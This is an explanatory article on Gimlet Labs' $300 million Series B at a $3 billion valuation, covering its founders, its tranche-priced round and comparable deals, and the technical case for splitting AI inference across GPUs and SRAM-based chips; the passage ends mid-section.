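# Gimlet Labs' $300 million funding round at a $3 billion valuation

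## What happened in September 2026, and what does Gimlet Labs do?

Gimlet Labs is a San Francisco company that runs trained AI models for other businesses and splits the work among several kinds of computer chip. On 4 September 2026, it announced that it had raised $300 million in a Series B at a $3 billion valuation, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A Series B is usually a startup's second large round of venture funding after its seed money. According to the company's press release (Gimlet Labs, 2026), customers can send their work to Gimlet's cloud or have Gimlet run its software on their own machines.

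Most public information about Gimlet comes from the company, its investors and the chip makers it works with. Even the headline figures in The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* come from a company statement.

### The founders and their earlier company

Zain Asgar, the chief executive, founded Gimlet with Michelle Nguyen, Omid Azizi, Natalie Serrino and James Bartlett. Eclipse, one of the investors, names all five as founders, and all five signed the company's post about the new round, though some early press coverage listed only four.

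They had already worked together at Pixie Labs, a startup that Asgar co-founded and ran. Pixie made monitoring software for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The software collected data on how a program behaved without requiring engineers to add measuring code, as they normally would. On 10 December 2020 New Relic (2020), a larger company in the same field, announced an agreement to buy Pixie, which had launched publicly at the start of that October, according to SiliconANGLE's *Two months after launch, monitoring startup Pixie Labs acquired by New Relic* (2020). Nguyen designed Pixie's core data system and Azizi its data collector, while Serrino and Bartlett were founding engineers, according to *Menlo's Investment in Gimlet* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, the lead investor in Gimlet's previous round.

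Asgar's background is in chips. He started at Nvidia as an undergraduate intern, worked there throughout a doctorate on energy-efficient graphics processors, and later joined the Google project that became Google Lens, an image-search tool. In Cerebral Valley's *Gimlet is Making AI Infrastructure 10X More Powerful*, an interview from March 2026, he said Pixie had taught him that a 20% improvement won't persuade customers to risk running their whole system on a startup's software, because they first ask how long their own engineers would need to build the same thing. He said the improvement has to be several-fold. This partly explains why Gimlet advertises its gains as multiples.

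Eclipse says Gimlet was founded in 2023 and grew out of a Stanford research project. Asgar is an adjunct professor at Stanford and co-leads a research team called the Portable Accelerator Group. He says Gimlet had about ten people at the start of 2025 and 29 at the end.

### From software to data centres

Gimlet launched publicly on 22 October 2025 with $12 million in funding. Moving an AI model from one make of chip to another normally takes a good deal of engineering. Gimlet offered software that would do this automatically, and would also split a job into parts and send each part to the chip that suited it, as SiliconANGLE's *Gimlet Labs launches with $12M to port AI agents across chips* (2025) describes. In its launch post, Gimlet Labs promised developers a platform it would host itself, alongside the software it was installing in other people's data centres.

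In December 2025 the emphasis was still on cost. Asgar was arguing for a mix of new GPUs, older GPUs and ordinary processors as a way to make AI agents affordable, judging by the summary of TWIML AI's *Scaling Agentic Inference Across Heterogeneous Compute with Zain Asgar* (2025). By March 2026 the company was managing data centres with mixed chips, according to CRN's *AI Inference Software Startup Gimlet Labs Raises $80M In Series A Funding*. Gimlet Labs' own post from that month, *Announcing Gimlet's Series A Raise*, mentions difficulties the team had not expected, including chips with different heat profiles and "literal plumbing".

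Asgar explained the change in a Bloomberg interview, which Z Potentials' *速递｜AI算力调度公司Gimlet Labs获3亿美元投资，估值已达30亿美元* (2026) recounts in Chinese. The team had worked out how to spread a job over different chips. When it went to install the software, it found that most customers did not know how to set up the hardware, since different chips often need different cooling systems or run at different temperatures. Nobody was building data centres for mixed chips, so Gimlet began helping customers build them and building its own. Asgar added that the company now concentrates on running models at very high speed, because the benefit of mixing chips is most visible there.

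The lead investor gives much the same account. *Investing in Gimlet* (Raghuram, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that expanded from compilers into networking, and then into power, cooling and construction. Raghu Raghuram sits on Gimlet's board, so this account is not independent.

Gimlet also had a commercial reason to run its own cloud, which a former Intel executive who now works there explained to Sekar and Lyons in *Gimlet's Cross-Vendor Inference Cloud*, an episode of their chip-industry podcast. She said some large AI companies want somebody else to cover part of the cost of new data centres, while younger companies cannot commit to hardware and just want to buy output. With its own cloud, Gimlet can serve those younger companies and charge them extra for speed. She expects income from one side of the business to help pay for equipment on the other.

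After the funding round, on 28 September, the chip maker Cerebras agreed to supply Gimlet with systems able to draw roughly 100 megawatts, which Gimlet will maintain and operate, as Cherney (2026) reports in *Cerebras to supply AI systems to cloud computing startup Gimlet Labs*. Gimlet is also designing a server without a motherboard for use outside data centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gimlet Labs nabs $300M for its disaggregated inference platform* (2026). It is hard to tell how much of this exists yet. Gimlet has announced a pipeline of data-centre projects measured in gigawatts but has not disclosed how much of it is under development, as Ticong (2026) points out in *Gimlet Labs Secures $300M to Scale AI Infrastructure Capacity*.

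### One chatbot request, from input to answer

Gimlet sells inference as a service, which means running a model after it has been trained. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and inference uses those weights without changing them each time someone asks a question.

Suppose a user pastes a 6,000-word contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary of the termination clauses. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. English text has roughly four tokens for every three words, so the contract is about 8,000 tokens long.

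The model then processes the whole input, a phase engineers call prefill. All 8,000 tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process them in parallel with very large multiplications, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. In each of its layers, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant, then uses their values. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

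A token's keys and values do not change once computed, so the system stores them for reuse in the KV cache, which can get large. In a model with 80 layers that keeps 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number, one token takes up about 330 kilobytes. The contract takes up about 2.6 gigabytes for a single user.

The model generates the rest of the answer in the decode phase, one token at a time. In ordinary decoding, each token depends on the one before it, so the system feeds each new token back into the model to compute the next. A 1,000-token summary therefore takes 999 more passes through the model after the first token. Without the cache, the model would have to process the contract again for every new token, for a total of about 8.5 million token positions instead of 9,000.

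Each decode pass for a single user involves rather little arithmetic. But the chip has to fetch the weights and the KV cache from memory every time, and so the limit is usually memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. (SiliconANGLE's report of the 2025 launch had this backwards and assigned the heavy memory demand to the processing of the prompt. Menlo Ventures and Gimlet both describe prefill as limited by computation and decode by memory.)

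A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose chip found in every computer. It has a modest number of powerful cores and can run any program. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that do the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers designed it to draw images, and this parallelism also made it the standard chip for AI. An accelerator is any chip built to speed up a particular kind of computation. That includes GPUs, but people in the industry often use the word for newer, more specialised designs such as those of Cerebras. Gimlet's press release also separates GPUs from "purpose-built accelerators".

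### Throughput and interactivity

A company that runs a chatbot groups requests from many users into a batch and processes them together on one machine. In each decode pass, the machine produces one new token for every request. It fetches the weights only once per pass, regardless of the batch size. But each request has its own KV cache to fetch and requires additional arithmetic, so a pass over a bigger batch takes longer.

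Here is how that might work out on one machine, with figures invented to keep the sums easy:

| Users in the batch | Time per decode pass | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Time to produce 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 milliseconds | 100 | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| 200 | 40 milliseconds | 25 | 5,000 | 40 seconds |

The third column is interactivity, the speed one person experiences, and the fourth is throughput, the output of the whole system. With the larger batch, the operator gets five times as many tokens from the same machine, but each user waits four times as long. Operators often divide throughput by electrical power because they are short of power. If this machine drew 10 kilowatts in both cases, it would deliver 100 tokens per second per kilowatt with the small batch and 500 with the large one.

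Serrino told Sekar and Lyons that improving one of the two measures worsens the other, though one would expect them to rise together, because operators can produce tokens more efficiently when they have more time to deliver them. Raghuram and colleagues argue that ordinary users already get slower responses because AI companies are trying to produce more tokens with the same electricity.

Gimlet says it aims to loosen this trade-off. *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two companies set a target of up to 3,000 tokens per second, compared with the hundreds they consider typical of fast services today. At 3,000 tokens per second, the 1,000-token summary would take a third of a second. The companies already run a joint system for private customers, but they have not reported reaching that speed on it.

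### Why agents make delay expensive

Twenty-five tokens per second is more than enough for a person reading a chatbot's answer. Adults read around four words a second, which is between five and six tokens.

Agents remove this ceiling. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps. The model chooses an action, such as searching a folder or running a test, other software performs it, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next call. Nobody has to read the intermediate output, so each step can begin as soon as the last one ends. Asgar, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write in *Announcing Gimlet's Series B* that agents often need dozens of calls in sequence, and Menlo Ventures also speaks of dozens, but neither gives a measurement. Gimlet's token estimates are even less precise. In October 2025 it put agents at 5 to 15 times the output of a chat model,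 and five months later at "orders of magnitude" more.

Suppose a coding task requires 40 model calls, each of which needs the result of the one before. If each call takes 10 seconds, the model accounts for 400 seconds of waiting, or nearly seven minutes. At 2 seconds a call, the wait is 80 seconds. A programmer will probably sit through the shorter wait but do something else during the longer one. Adding machines would let the operator serve more programmers at once, but it would shorten this task only if the machines also made each call faster.

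Some work benefits little from faster inference. A company that classifies a million documents overnight needs high throughput and a low price, and has no reason to pay extra for speed. Even for agents, faster inference shortens only the time spent on inference. If each of the 40 steps also spends 3 seconds running a tool, the totals become 520 seconds and 200 seconds, so a model that runs five times faster finishes the whole job only 2.6 times faster. Serrino raised a version of this problem with Sekar and Lyons. A coding agent today often runs its tools on the user's laptop while the model runs on a distant server, so every step has to cross the network between them. Gimlet's answer is to run the tools, where possible, on CPUs in the same data centre as the model.

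## How was the $300 million raised, and what does the $3 billion valuation mean?

Gimlet announced three rounds of funding in less than eleven months, and each new round was several times larger than the last.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Total raised so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 22 October 2025 | $12 million | Factory | $12 million |
| Series A | 23 March 2026 | $80 million | Menlo Ventures | $92 million |
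| Series B | 4 September 2026 | $300 million | Andreessen Horowitz | $392 million |

The seed round also included angel investors, individuals who invest their own money. Z Potentials names three: Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of Intel; Dylan Field, who runs the design software company Figma; and Raghu Raghuram, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who later led his firm's investment in the Series B. An early stake lets an investor see a company up close, and it also means the investor benefits personally from a high price later.

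Eclipse, Prosperity7 and Triatomic joined Menlo and Factory in the Series A, according to CRN, and all five invested again in September. In its September press release, Gimlet Labs (2026) said it would use the new money to build out its cloud operations and hire staff.

### Financial and strategic investors

Asgar and colleagues list 18 investors in the Series B. The press release gives the most prominence to Andreessen Horowitz, followed by Sapphire Ventures, which it calls a "major investor". Most of the 18 are financial investors, which mainly aim to sell their shares later at a profit. They include venture capital firms such as Emergence and Wing Ventures, the investment firm Tiger Global, and two trading firms, Hudson River Trading and XTX Markets.

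Arm, Samsung Ventures and M12 are strategic investors, because they or their parent companies could benefit from Gimlet's technology. Arm designs processors that other companies build into their products, Samsung makes memory chips, and M12 belongs to Microsoft, which runs one of the largest cloud computing services. A strategic investor wants a profit, but it may also want an early look at a technology or a new market for its products.

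Gimlet is working with Arm to make its software run on the various forms of Arm's chip technology, according to Z Potentials' account of Bloomberg's interview with Asgar. That doesn't make Arm a customer. Gimlet has said that one of the three largest cloud companies is a customer, and Asgar told Bloomberg that financial firms are among the others, but he declined to name any. Microsoft and the two trading firms are investors, but that isn't evidence that they are among these unnamed customers.

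The press release names the chip makers Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Cerebras and d-Matrix as partners, but none of them is among the 18 investors. Tan's seed investment was his own, not Intel's.

### What the $3 billion measures

A startup's valuation is the price of one new share in a funding round multiplied by the company's total number of shares, so investors who buy a small part of the company set a price for all of it.

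A pre-money valuation is the value a company and its investors agree on before the new money arrives, and a post-money valuation includes that money. If $3 billion is Gimlet's post-money valuation, the company was valued at $2.7 billion before the round and the investors got 10% of it for their $300 million. If $3 billion is the pre-money valuation, the post-money valuation is $3.3 billion and the investors got 9.1%.

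Gimlet wrote that the round was "bringing its current valuation to $3 billion". This describes the company after the investment, so the figure is almost certainly post-money, although the press release doesn't use the term. If it were pre-money, the new investors' share of the company would be less than one percentage point smaller. The Information gives the valuation only as "about" $3 billion.

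A valuation of this kind can also overstate what a company is worth, because it multiplies the price of a preferred share by the number of all shares, including common shares that may be worth less. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back first if the company sells for a low price. Founders and employees usually hold common shares, which lack this protection. Gimlet has not published its terms, but under the most common ones its investors could claim the first $392 million of any sale. If a buyer paid exactly that, the founders and employees might get nothing.

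### The three tranches

The calculation above also assumes that all the new investors paid the same price. The week after Gimlet's announcement, The Information reported that Gimlet raised the money in three separate parts, called tranches.

Tranches can all be sold at the same price, for example when an investor agrees to pay in instalments, each due when the company reaches a target. But AI startups in 2026 have often sold shares at two or more prices within what they present as one round, and Gimlet's press release gives a single total and a single valuation.

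Here is a hypothetical example of what different prices would do. All the share numbers and prices are invented. Suppose that founders, employees and earlier investors held 100 million shares before the round, and that Gimlet then sold 20 million more:

| Tranche | Price per share | Shares sold | Money raised | Valuation after the tranche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | 10 million | $100 million | $1.1 billion |
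| Second | $15 | 5 million | $75 million | $1.725 billion |
| Third | $25 | 5 million | $125 million | $3 billion |
| All three | $15 on average | 20 million | $300 million | |

The company could truthfully announce that it had raised $300 million and reached a $3 billion valuation, since 120 million shares at $25 come to $3 billion. But the new investors would have paid an average of $15 a share, which values the whole company at $1.8 billion. They would own a sixth of it instead of the tenth that $300 million would buy at a $3 billion valuation. Investors in the first tranche would have paid $100 million for shares worth $250 million at the latest price.

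The invented prices determine the size of these effects but not their direction. If the last tranche set the $3 billion valuation and an earlier one was priced lower, the new investors own more than 10% of Gimlet, and everyone who held shares before the round owns correspondingly less.

In *Why AI Startups Are Selling the Same Equity at Two Different Prices*, Temkin attributes such deals to the time fundraising takes. The most sought-after startups used to raise several rounds in quick succession, each at a higher price, which kept founders away from their products. Lead investors then devised deals with more than one price.

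The prices can be far apart. In March, Starcloud, a startup that wants to put data centres in space, gave its valuation as $1.1 billion after a $170 million round. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* reports, citing two people familiar with the deal, that the venture firm Benchmark had led the first part of the round at a valuation of $250 million and that the second part closed days later.

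It is unclear how common this is. Weston Moyer, an investor at MVP Ventures, told Newcomer that about a quarter of the deals he had seen in recent months had two valuations, and six other early-stage investors gave similar estimates. Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*, by Louis Lehot, a partner at the law firm, cites a much lower number from Carta, which keeps share records for startups and had found 20 such deals in the preceding six to twelve months. Carta counted actual deals, but only among companies in its data. Moyer and the other investors were estimating from memory, and they probably see a disproportionate number of fashionable deals.

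Investors who defend these deals argue that a famous firm's money is worth more because its name helps a young company attract attention. Lehot thinks a higher second price is fair if something important happened between the tranches, such as a large new contract. Gimlet has reported billions of dollars in contracted revenue since March, so its prospects may well have changed in that time, but it has not said when it signed the contracts.

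The strongest complaints are about what other people are told. Brendan Foody, who runs the AI-training company Mercor, called it "deceptive" for investors to buy at two prices and talk only about the higher one. A Sequoia partner replied that the practice was rare. Employees have the most reason to care. In the example above, a new recruit who valued an offer of shares at $25 each would be using a higher price than the one at which most of the new money was invested. Lehot also warns founders that investors in the next round will discover the lower price and ask what changed.

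### Did the valuation rise 16 times or 7.5 times?

The Information reports that the new valuation is 16 times the last one in PitchBook, a database of private companies. That implies an earlier valuation of about $190 million. Gimlet's Series A valuation has also been reported as about $400 million, though the origin of that figure is less certain. If it is correct, the new valuation is about 7.5 times the Series A valuation.

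The $190 million valuation probably didn't apply to the whole Series A. If it was post-money, the $80 million that Gimlet raised would have bought more than 40% of the company. Even if it was pre-money, the investors would have received about 30%. Founders seldom give up so much in one round, especially if they have already sold a company and are adding customers quickly. At a post-money valuation of $400 million, the same investment would buy 20%, which is ordinary for a Series A.

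Sail Research, a similar company, provides a rough comparison. It is building an inference platform for agents that work for hours at a time. Fortune (2026) reported in June that it had raised $80 million in seed and Series A funding at a $450 million valuation. If that valuation is post-money, its investors bought about 18% of the company.

The two figures may both be right but refer to different times. PitchBook may still have been showing a valuation from before the Series A, or from a lower-priced first part of that round. Something similar may have happened with Serval, another AI startup, which PitchBook valued at about $232 million when the headline figure was $1 billion, according to AI CERTs, a weak source. Neither explanation is confirmed for Gimlet, and the two figures can't be reconciled without knowing what PitchBook recorded and when. The 7.5-fold increase is probably the better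 estimate of the change since March.

Either starting point was high for a company of Gimlet's age. According to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026), the median Series A valuation in the first quarter of 2026 was $55 million outside AI, and might reach $300 million for startups building foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. AI companies received more than 60% of the venture money Carta recorded that quarter.

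Both multiples also use the full $3 billion valuation. At the average price in the hypothetical example, Gimlet's valuation would be $1.8 billion, or 4.5 times $400 million.

### Why investors paid this price

According to Z Potentials, Asgar told Bloomberg that the round came together quickly because several investors sent unsolicited term sheets, which are short documents proposing a price and the main conditions. Asgar has an interest in making Gimlet's shares look sought after, but competing offers would help explain the high valuation. They might also help explain the three tranches, if the offers arrived at different times and prices, though this is speculation.

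Andreessen Horowitz's argument for investing starts with electricity. Raghuram and colleagues write that demand for inference grows as fast as software spreads, while power plants, data centres and chip factories can't be built that quickly. They list shortages of nearly everything AI companies need, from turbines and transformers to memory chips. In these conditions, a company that gets more tokens from each watt is in effect adding capacity.

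The partners then argue that no single processor can do this for every kind of work, since a voice assistant, a batch job and a coding agent each need a different balance of speed, throughput and cost. They expect GPUs to remain the foundation of AI computing, with other chips working beside them. Combining the chips is difficult because their makers never designed them to work together. The partners believe Gimlet has solved this problem, and cite gains of up to ten times in throughput and interactivity for the same power, and two very large customers. Raghuram told Bloomberg that the craziest thing about the AI boom was its dependence on one set of technology built around Nvidia's chips.

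Sapphire Ventures' *Backing Gimlet Labs* focuses more on waste. The firm says existing GPU fleets often run at just 10% to 50% utilisation, and it expects several chip designs to succeed side by side. As evidence that the industry is already moving this way, it cites Nvidia's $20 billion licence for the technology of the chip maker Groq and OpenAI's 750-megawatt deal with Cerebras. These deals support the idea that AI companies will use several kinds of chip, but they are weaker evidence that those companies will need Gimlet to combine them.

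The general argument about scarce power doesn't depend on Gimlet's own claims, but the argument for this company largely does. Andreessen Horowitz's post carries a disclaimer that some of its information comes from companies in its portfolio and that the firm has not independently verified it. This is standard legal text, and the partners may have checked Gimlet's claims before investing, but their post can't serve as a second confirmation of the tenfold gain. Neither firm explains how it arrived at $3 billion.

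Some of Gimlet's backers also own shares in other companies that run AI models for customers. Sapphire has invested in Baseten, and Menlo in Modal. These investors are therefore betting partly on inference as a whole, and they don't need Gimlet to beat every rival.

### Other rounds in autumn 2026

Gimlet's valuation looks less unusual beside other AI infrastructure deals from the same season. Webrazzi's *Gimlet Labs, 3 milyar dolar değerleme üzerinden 300 milyon dolar yatırım aldı* (2026) appeared alongside news that Crusoe, which builds and runs AI data centres, had raised ten times as much at ten times the valuation. In August, Callosum, a newer competitor, raised $100 million in early funding from investors including a British public AI fund, according to Z Potentials.

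Modal allows a closer comparison because it has published its revenue. It rents GPU computing power to developers for running AI models and other code. *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its run rate, an estimate that projects recent sales over a full year, is now more than $1 billion.

| Company | Announced | Raised | Valuation | Share sold, if post-money | Yearly revenue, where known |
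|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gimlet | 4 September 2026 | $300 million | $3 billion | 10% | $10–100 million at its launch in October 2025 |
| Crusoe | 4 September 2026 | $3 billion | $30 billion | 10% | – |
| Modal | 14 October 2026 | $750 million | $15.75 billion | 4.8% | Over $1 billion |

Modal's investors valued it at a little under 16 times its yearly revenue. At the same ratio, Gimlet would need revenue of at least $190 million a year to be worth $3 billion. In its Series A press release, Gimlet Labs (2026) said only that it had launched with "eight-figure revenues", or between $10 million and $100 million. A $3 billion valuation is 30 to 300 times that revenue. The true multiple in September was probably lower, because Gimlet's sales had presumably grown since its launch, but the September announcement gave the value of its contracts instead of its current revenue.

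The two businesses also have different costs. Modal uses spare capacity from more than 20 cloud providers, while Gimlet is building its own data centres and will need a lot of equipment before it can deliver what it has sold. Investors might reasonably pay less for each dollar of Gimlet's revenue, unless they expect it to charge much more for its speed.

Modal's valuation has also risen very quickly, from $4.65 billion in May. Its chief executive says usage tripled over the same five months, so the price per unit of usage barely changed. Gimlet's investors are paying much more for future growth. Someone who bought at $3 billion will make five times their money only if Gimlet becomes worth roughly what Modal is worth today, or more if Gimlet issues new shares before then.

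## Why can several kinds of chip serve one AI model faster than one kind?

The investors' case for Gimlet depends on the claim that one AI model can run faster on several kinds of chip than on the best single kind. This is plausible because every chip design trades memory speed against memory size and arithmetic capacity, and the parts of a model need these three in very different proportions.

### Operations per byte

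A computing job's arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations it does for each byte it fetches from memory. Each chip has a matching ratio, its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. If a job's intensity is below the chip's ratio, the arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives, and if it is above, the chip's arithmetic speed is the limit. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the speed a chip can reach as the smaller of P and B × I, where P is its peak number of operations per second, B its bandwidth in bytes per second and I the job's intensity.

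Nvidia lists its current data-centre GPU, Rubin, at 17.5 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth, which is about 910 operations per byte. Some published calculations give a lower ratio because they use the 22 TB/s that Nvidia first announced, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*.

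To process one token, the chip does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each weight. If each weight is one byte, decode for a single user requires two operations per byte fetched. A Rubin GPU could do 910 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so its arithmetic units would be busy about 0.2% of the time. In prefill, a server typically processes a long prompt in chunks. With 2,000 tokens in a chunk, the GPU has to do 4,000 operations with each weight it fetches, far more than it can finish in the time the fetch takes.

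*Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (Tschand, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard and Nvidia, calculated these intensities for three recent models. Only the prefill stage ever exceeded the GPU's ratio.

### Batching shares the weights but not the cache

Serving users in a batch raises the number of operations per byte, because all of them share each fetch of the weights. Ten users bring it to 20, and about 455 would bring it to 910. But users don't share their KV caches, so the work on those caches stays limited by memory however large the batch is.

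The table shows the effect for a model with 60 billion parameters, at one byte each, on one Rubin GPU. Every user has pasted in the 8,000-token contract from the earlier example, so each has a 2.6-gigabyte cache. The calculation includes only the time needed to read memory at full bandwidth, so real speeds would be lower.

| Users | Data read per pass | Time per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
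|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 GB | 3.3 ms | 307 | 307 |
| 10 | 86 GB | 4.5 ms | 223 | 2,230 |
| 80 | 270 GB | 14 ms | 71 | 5,700 |

Going from one user to ten raises total output sevenfold and slows each user by only about a quarter, because the GPU still spends most of each pass reading the weights. Adding another 70 users multiplies output by only 2.6, cuts each user's remaining speed by two-thirds, and nearly fills the GPU's memory. Even with 80 users, the arithmetic would take less than one millisecond of the 14-millisecond pass.

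A single user can't get more than 307 tokens per second here at any batch size, because the GPU can't read the weights any faster. An operator can spread the model over several GPUs to use their combined bandwidth, but the GPUs must then constantly exchange partial results. With the small batches that fast service requires, the fixed overhead of this coordination can exceed the time saved, as Nvidia acknowledges in a post about its own systems.

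### Memory beside the chip and memory on it

A GPU's main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Rubin has eight stacks. An SRAM-centric chip keeps its data in SRAM, a kind of memory built from ordinary transistors on the same silicon as the arithmetic units. SRAM is fast and saves energy because data travels a very short distance over many wires. Patel and Singh say that fetching data from off-chip memory uses 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an on-chip access.

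SRAM's drawback is that it takes up a lot of space. An SRAM cell normally needs six transistors to store one bit, while an HBM cell needs one transistor and a capacitor, so a processor has room for very little SRAM.

One example is Corsair, a card made by Gimlet's partner d-Matrix. It has 2 GB of SRAM spread over eight small chips, with a combined bandwidth of 150 TB/s, according to *CORSAIR* (Bhoja, 2025), a presentation by d-Matrix's chief technology officer. The table compares Corsair with a Rubin GPU. Rubin's power figure is an estimate from *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026), and the other figures come from the manufacturers.

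| | Rubin GPU | Corsair card |
|---|---|---|
| Fast memory | 288 GB of HBM | 2 GB of SRAM |
| Bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 150 TB/s |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 17.5 quadrillion | 2.4 quadrillion |
| Operations per byte at which the two limits meet | 910 | 16 |
| Maximum power | about 1,800 W | 600 W |

Per watt, Corsair has about 23 times the GPU's bandwidth, while the GPU has about 2.4 times Corsair's arithmetic capacity and 48 times its memory. An operator short of electricity therefore has good reason to run prefill on the GPU and use Corsair for as much of decode as will fit.

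In March 2026 Gimlet Labs described a test that put a 1.6-billion-parameter model on Corsair. The model fits easily, since its weights take up 1.6 GB at one byte per parameter. Reading them once takes about 0.21 milliseconds at 7.5 TB/s, close to the bandwidth Hadidi lists for Google's TPU v7, an AI accelerator that uses HBM. It takes about 0.083 milliseconds on Rubin and 0.011 on Corsair. These figures assume that each chip reaches its full advertised bandwidth, and they leave out the KV cache, the arithmetic and any software delay.

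The weights of the larger, 60 GB model would fill at least 30 Corsair cards, with no room for any user's cache. At eight cards to a server, that is four servers and up to 18 kilowatts, for a model that takes up about a fifth of one GPU's memory. But if each card held a few layers and the cards worked one after another, reading the weights would take 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 3.1 on Rubin.

The cards could also share the work on every layer and read their weights simultaneously, but then the delays between them would add up. Bhoja gives a delay of 115 nanoseconds between neighbouring chips, 650 nanoseconds through a switch and 2 microseconds between servers. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Corsair In-Memory Computing For AI Inference at Hot Chips 2025* (2025), a report on the talk, cites a d-Matrix figure of 2 milliseconds per token for a 70-billion-parameter model. Reading 70 GB at a single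 card's bandwidth would take less than half a millisecond, so memory speed evidently accounts for only part of that time.

HBM isn't cheap either. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary computer memory became much cheaper until the shortages of 2026. SRAM is part of the processor, so a buyer who needs more of it has to buy more processors.

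### Separating prefill from decode

Disaggregation means splitting one inference job between separate groups of hardware. The most common version runs prefill on one group and decode on another. A prefill machine sends the finished KV cache to a decode machine, which generates the whole answer.

Running prefill and decode on separate chips can help even if all the chips are identical. On a shared machine, one user's long prompt can hold up everyone waiting for their next token. Hadidi describes the split as standard industry practice. With different chips, the operator can also match each phase to suitable hardware, such as GPUs for prefill and SRAM-centric chips for decode. Asgar and colleagues say this split gives the lowest latency of those Gimlet uses. That makes sense when the decode chips have very fast memory, since no data has to move between the two groups of chips while the model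 is writing.

The KV cache crosses the network once per request, and the user waits for it. At 100 gigabytes per second, a plausible rate for a link between different kinds of accelerator, the contract's 2.6 GB cache takes 26 milliseconds to send. Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 42.9 GB for 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 70B, which has the same cache dimensions as the model in this example. Sending that cache at the same rate takes 0.43 seconds.

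The transfer saves time overall only if the answer is long enough. With enough Corsair cards to hold both the weights and the cache of the 60 GB model, decoding on the cards saves 2.8 milliseconds per token with the contract and 4.7 with the longer text. These savings make up for the transfer time after about 10 tokens for the contract and about 90 for the longer text. A summary will easily be longer than that, but the reply of an agent that reads a long history and then names one tool may not be. Over a link of 12.5 gigabytes per second, the answer for the longer text would have to exceed 700 tokens to save time.

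Engineers can shorten the wait by having the prefill machine send each layer's cache while it computes the next layer. In a long agent session, the decode machine can also keep the old cache and receive only the part for new tokens.

A harder problem is that the decode machines have to hold everything, including the model's weights and the caches of all current users. Tschand and colleagues calculated that each device in one decode group would need more than 3 terabytes of memory for GLM-5.2, a large recent model, with the biggest batch and longest context they considered.

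### Drafting on one chip and checking on another

A model normally writes one token per pass, but speculative decoding can let it write more than one. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, one after another. The large model then checks all the guesses in a single pass, fetching its weights only once. It can process every position in parallel, as in prefill, because the guessed tokens already exist.

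The large model accepts the guesses up to the first mistake and supplies its own token there. The draft model then starts again from that token. *Exstill* (2026), which proposes a dedicated drafting chip, explains that a suitable rule for accepting guesses leaves the statistical distribution of the answers unchanged. A bad draft model therefore slows the system but doesn't make its answers worse.

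*Pando* (2026) gives the gain as

speed-up = (tokens per round × time of one ordinary decode pass) ÷ (drafting time + checking time).

Suppose the 1.6-billion-parameter draft model makes eight guesses per round, and a round yields 4.4 tokens on average. The large model is the 60 GB one, running on a Rubin GPU, where an ordinary pass and a checking pass each take about 3.1 milliseconds. Drafting the eight guesses takes 0.67 milliseconds on the same GPU and 0.085 milliseconds on a Corsair card. The system runs 3.6 times faster than ordinary decoding with both models on the GPU, and 4.3 times faster with the draft model on Corsair. Most of the gain comes from speculative decoding, and the second chip adds only 18%.

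The second chip helps more when the large model can check guesses quickly. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Suppose, using invented figures, that it reads 6 GB for one token and 15 GB to check a whole round of guesses, since different tokens need different experts. The GPU alone would then run slightly slower with speculation than without it, because drafting would take twice as long as an ordinary pass. With the draft on Corsair, it would run 1.6 times faster. A sensible operator would use a smaller draft model or fewer guesses on the GPU, so the real gap would be narrower. Gimlet's March test used gpt-oss-120b, which is a mixture-of-experts model.

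Each chip keeps its own model's KV cache, so only the guessed tokens and the result of the check cross the network, a few bytes each way. But this exchange happens in every round, and the draft model normally has to wait for the result. In the example, Corsair saves 0.58 milliseconds of drafting per round, so a single GPU would be faster if the links and software added more delay than that.

Large batches also reduce the benefit. With 80 users and nine positions to check for each, the GPU does 1,440 operations per byte of weights. That is above its ratio of 910, so arithmetic becomes the limit and every wrong guess wastes computation. Speculative decoding therefore mainly speeds up small batches.

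### Splitting every layer in two

The third method divides the decode phase itself. A model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention reads the KV cache and combines the current token with information from earlier ones. The feed-forward part then passes the result through large weight matrices, separately for each token. The feed-forward parts hold about two-thirds of an ordinary model's weights.

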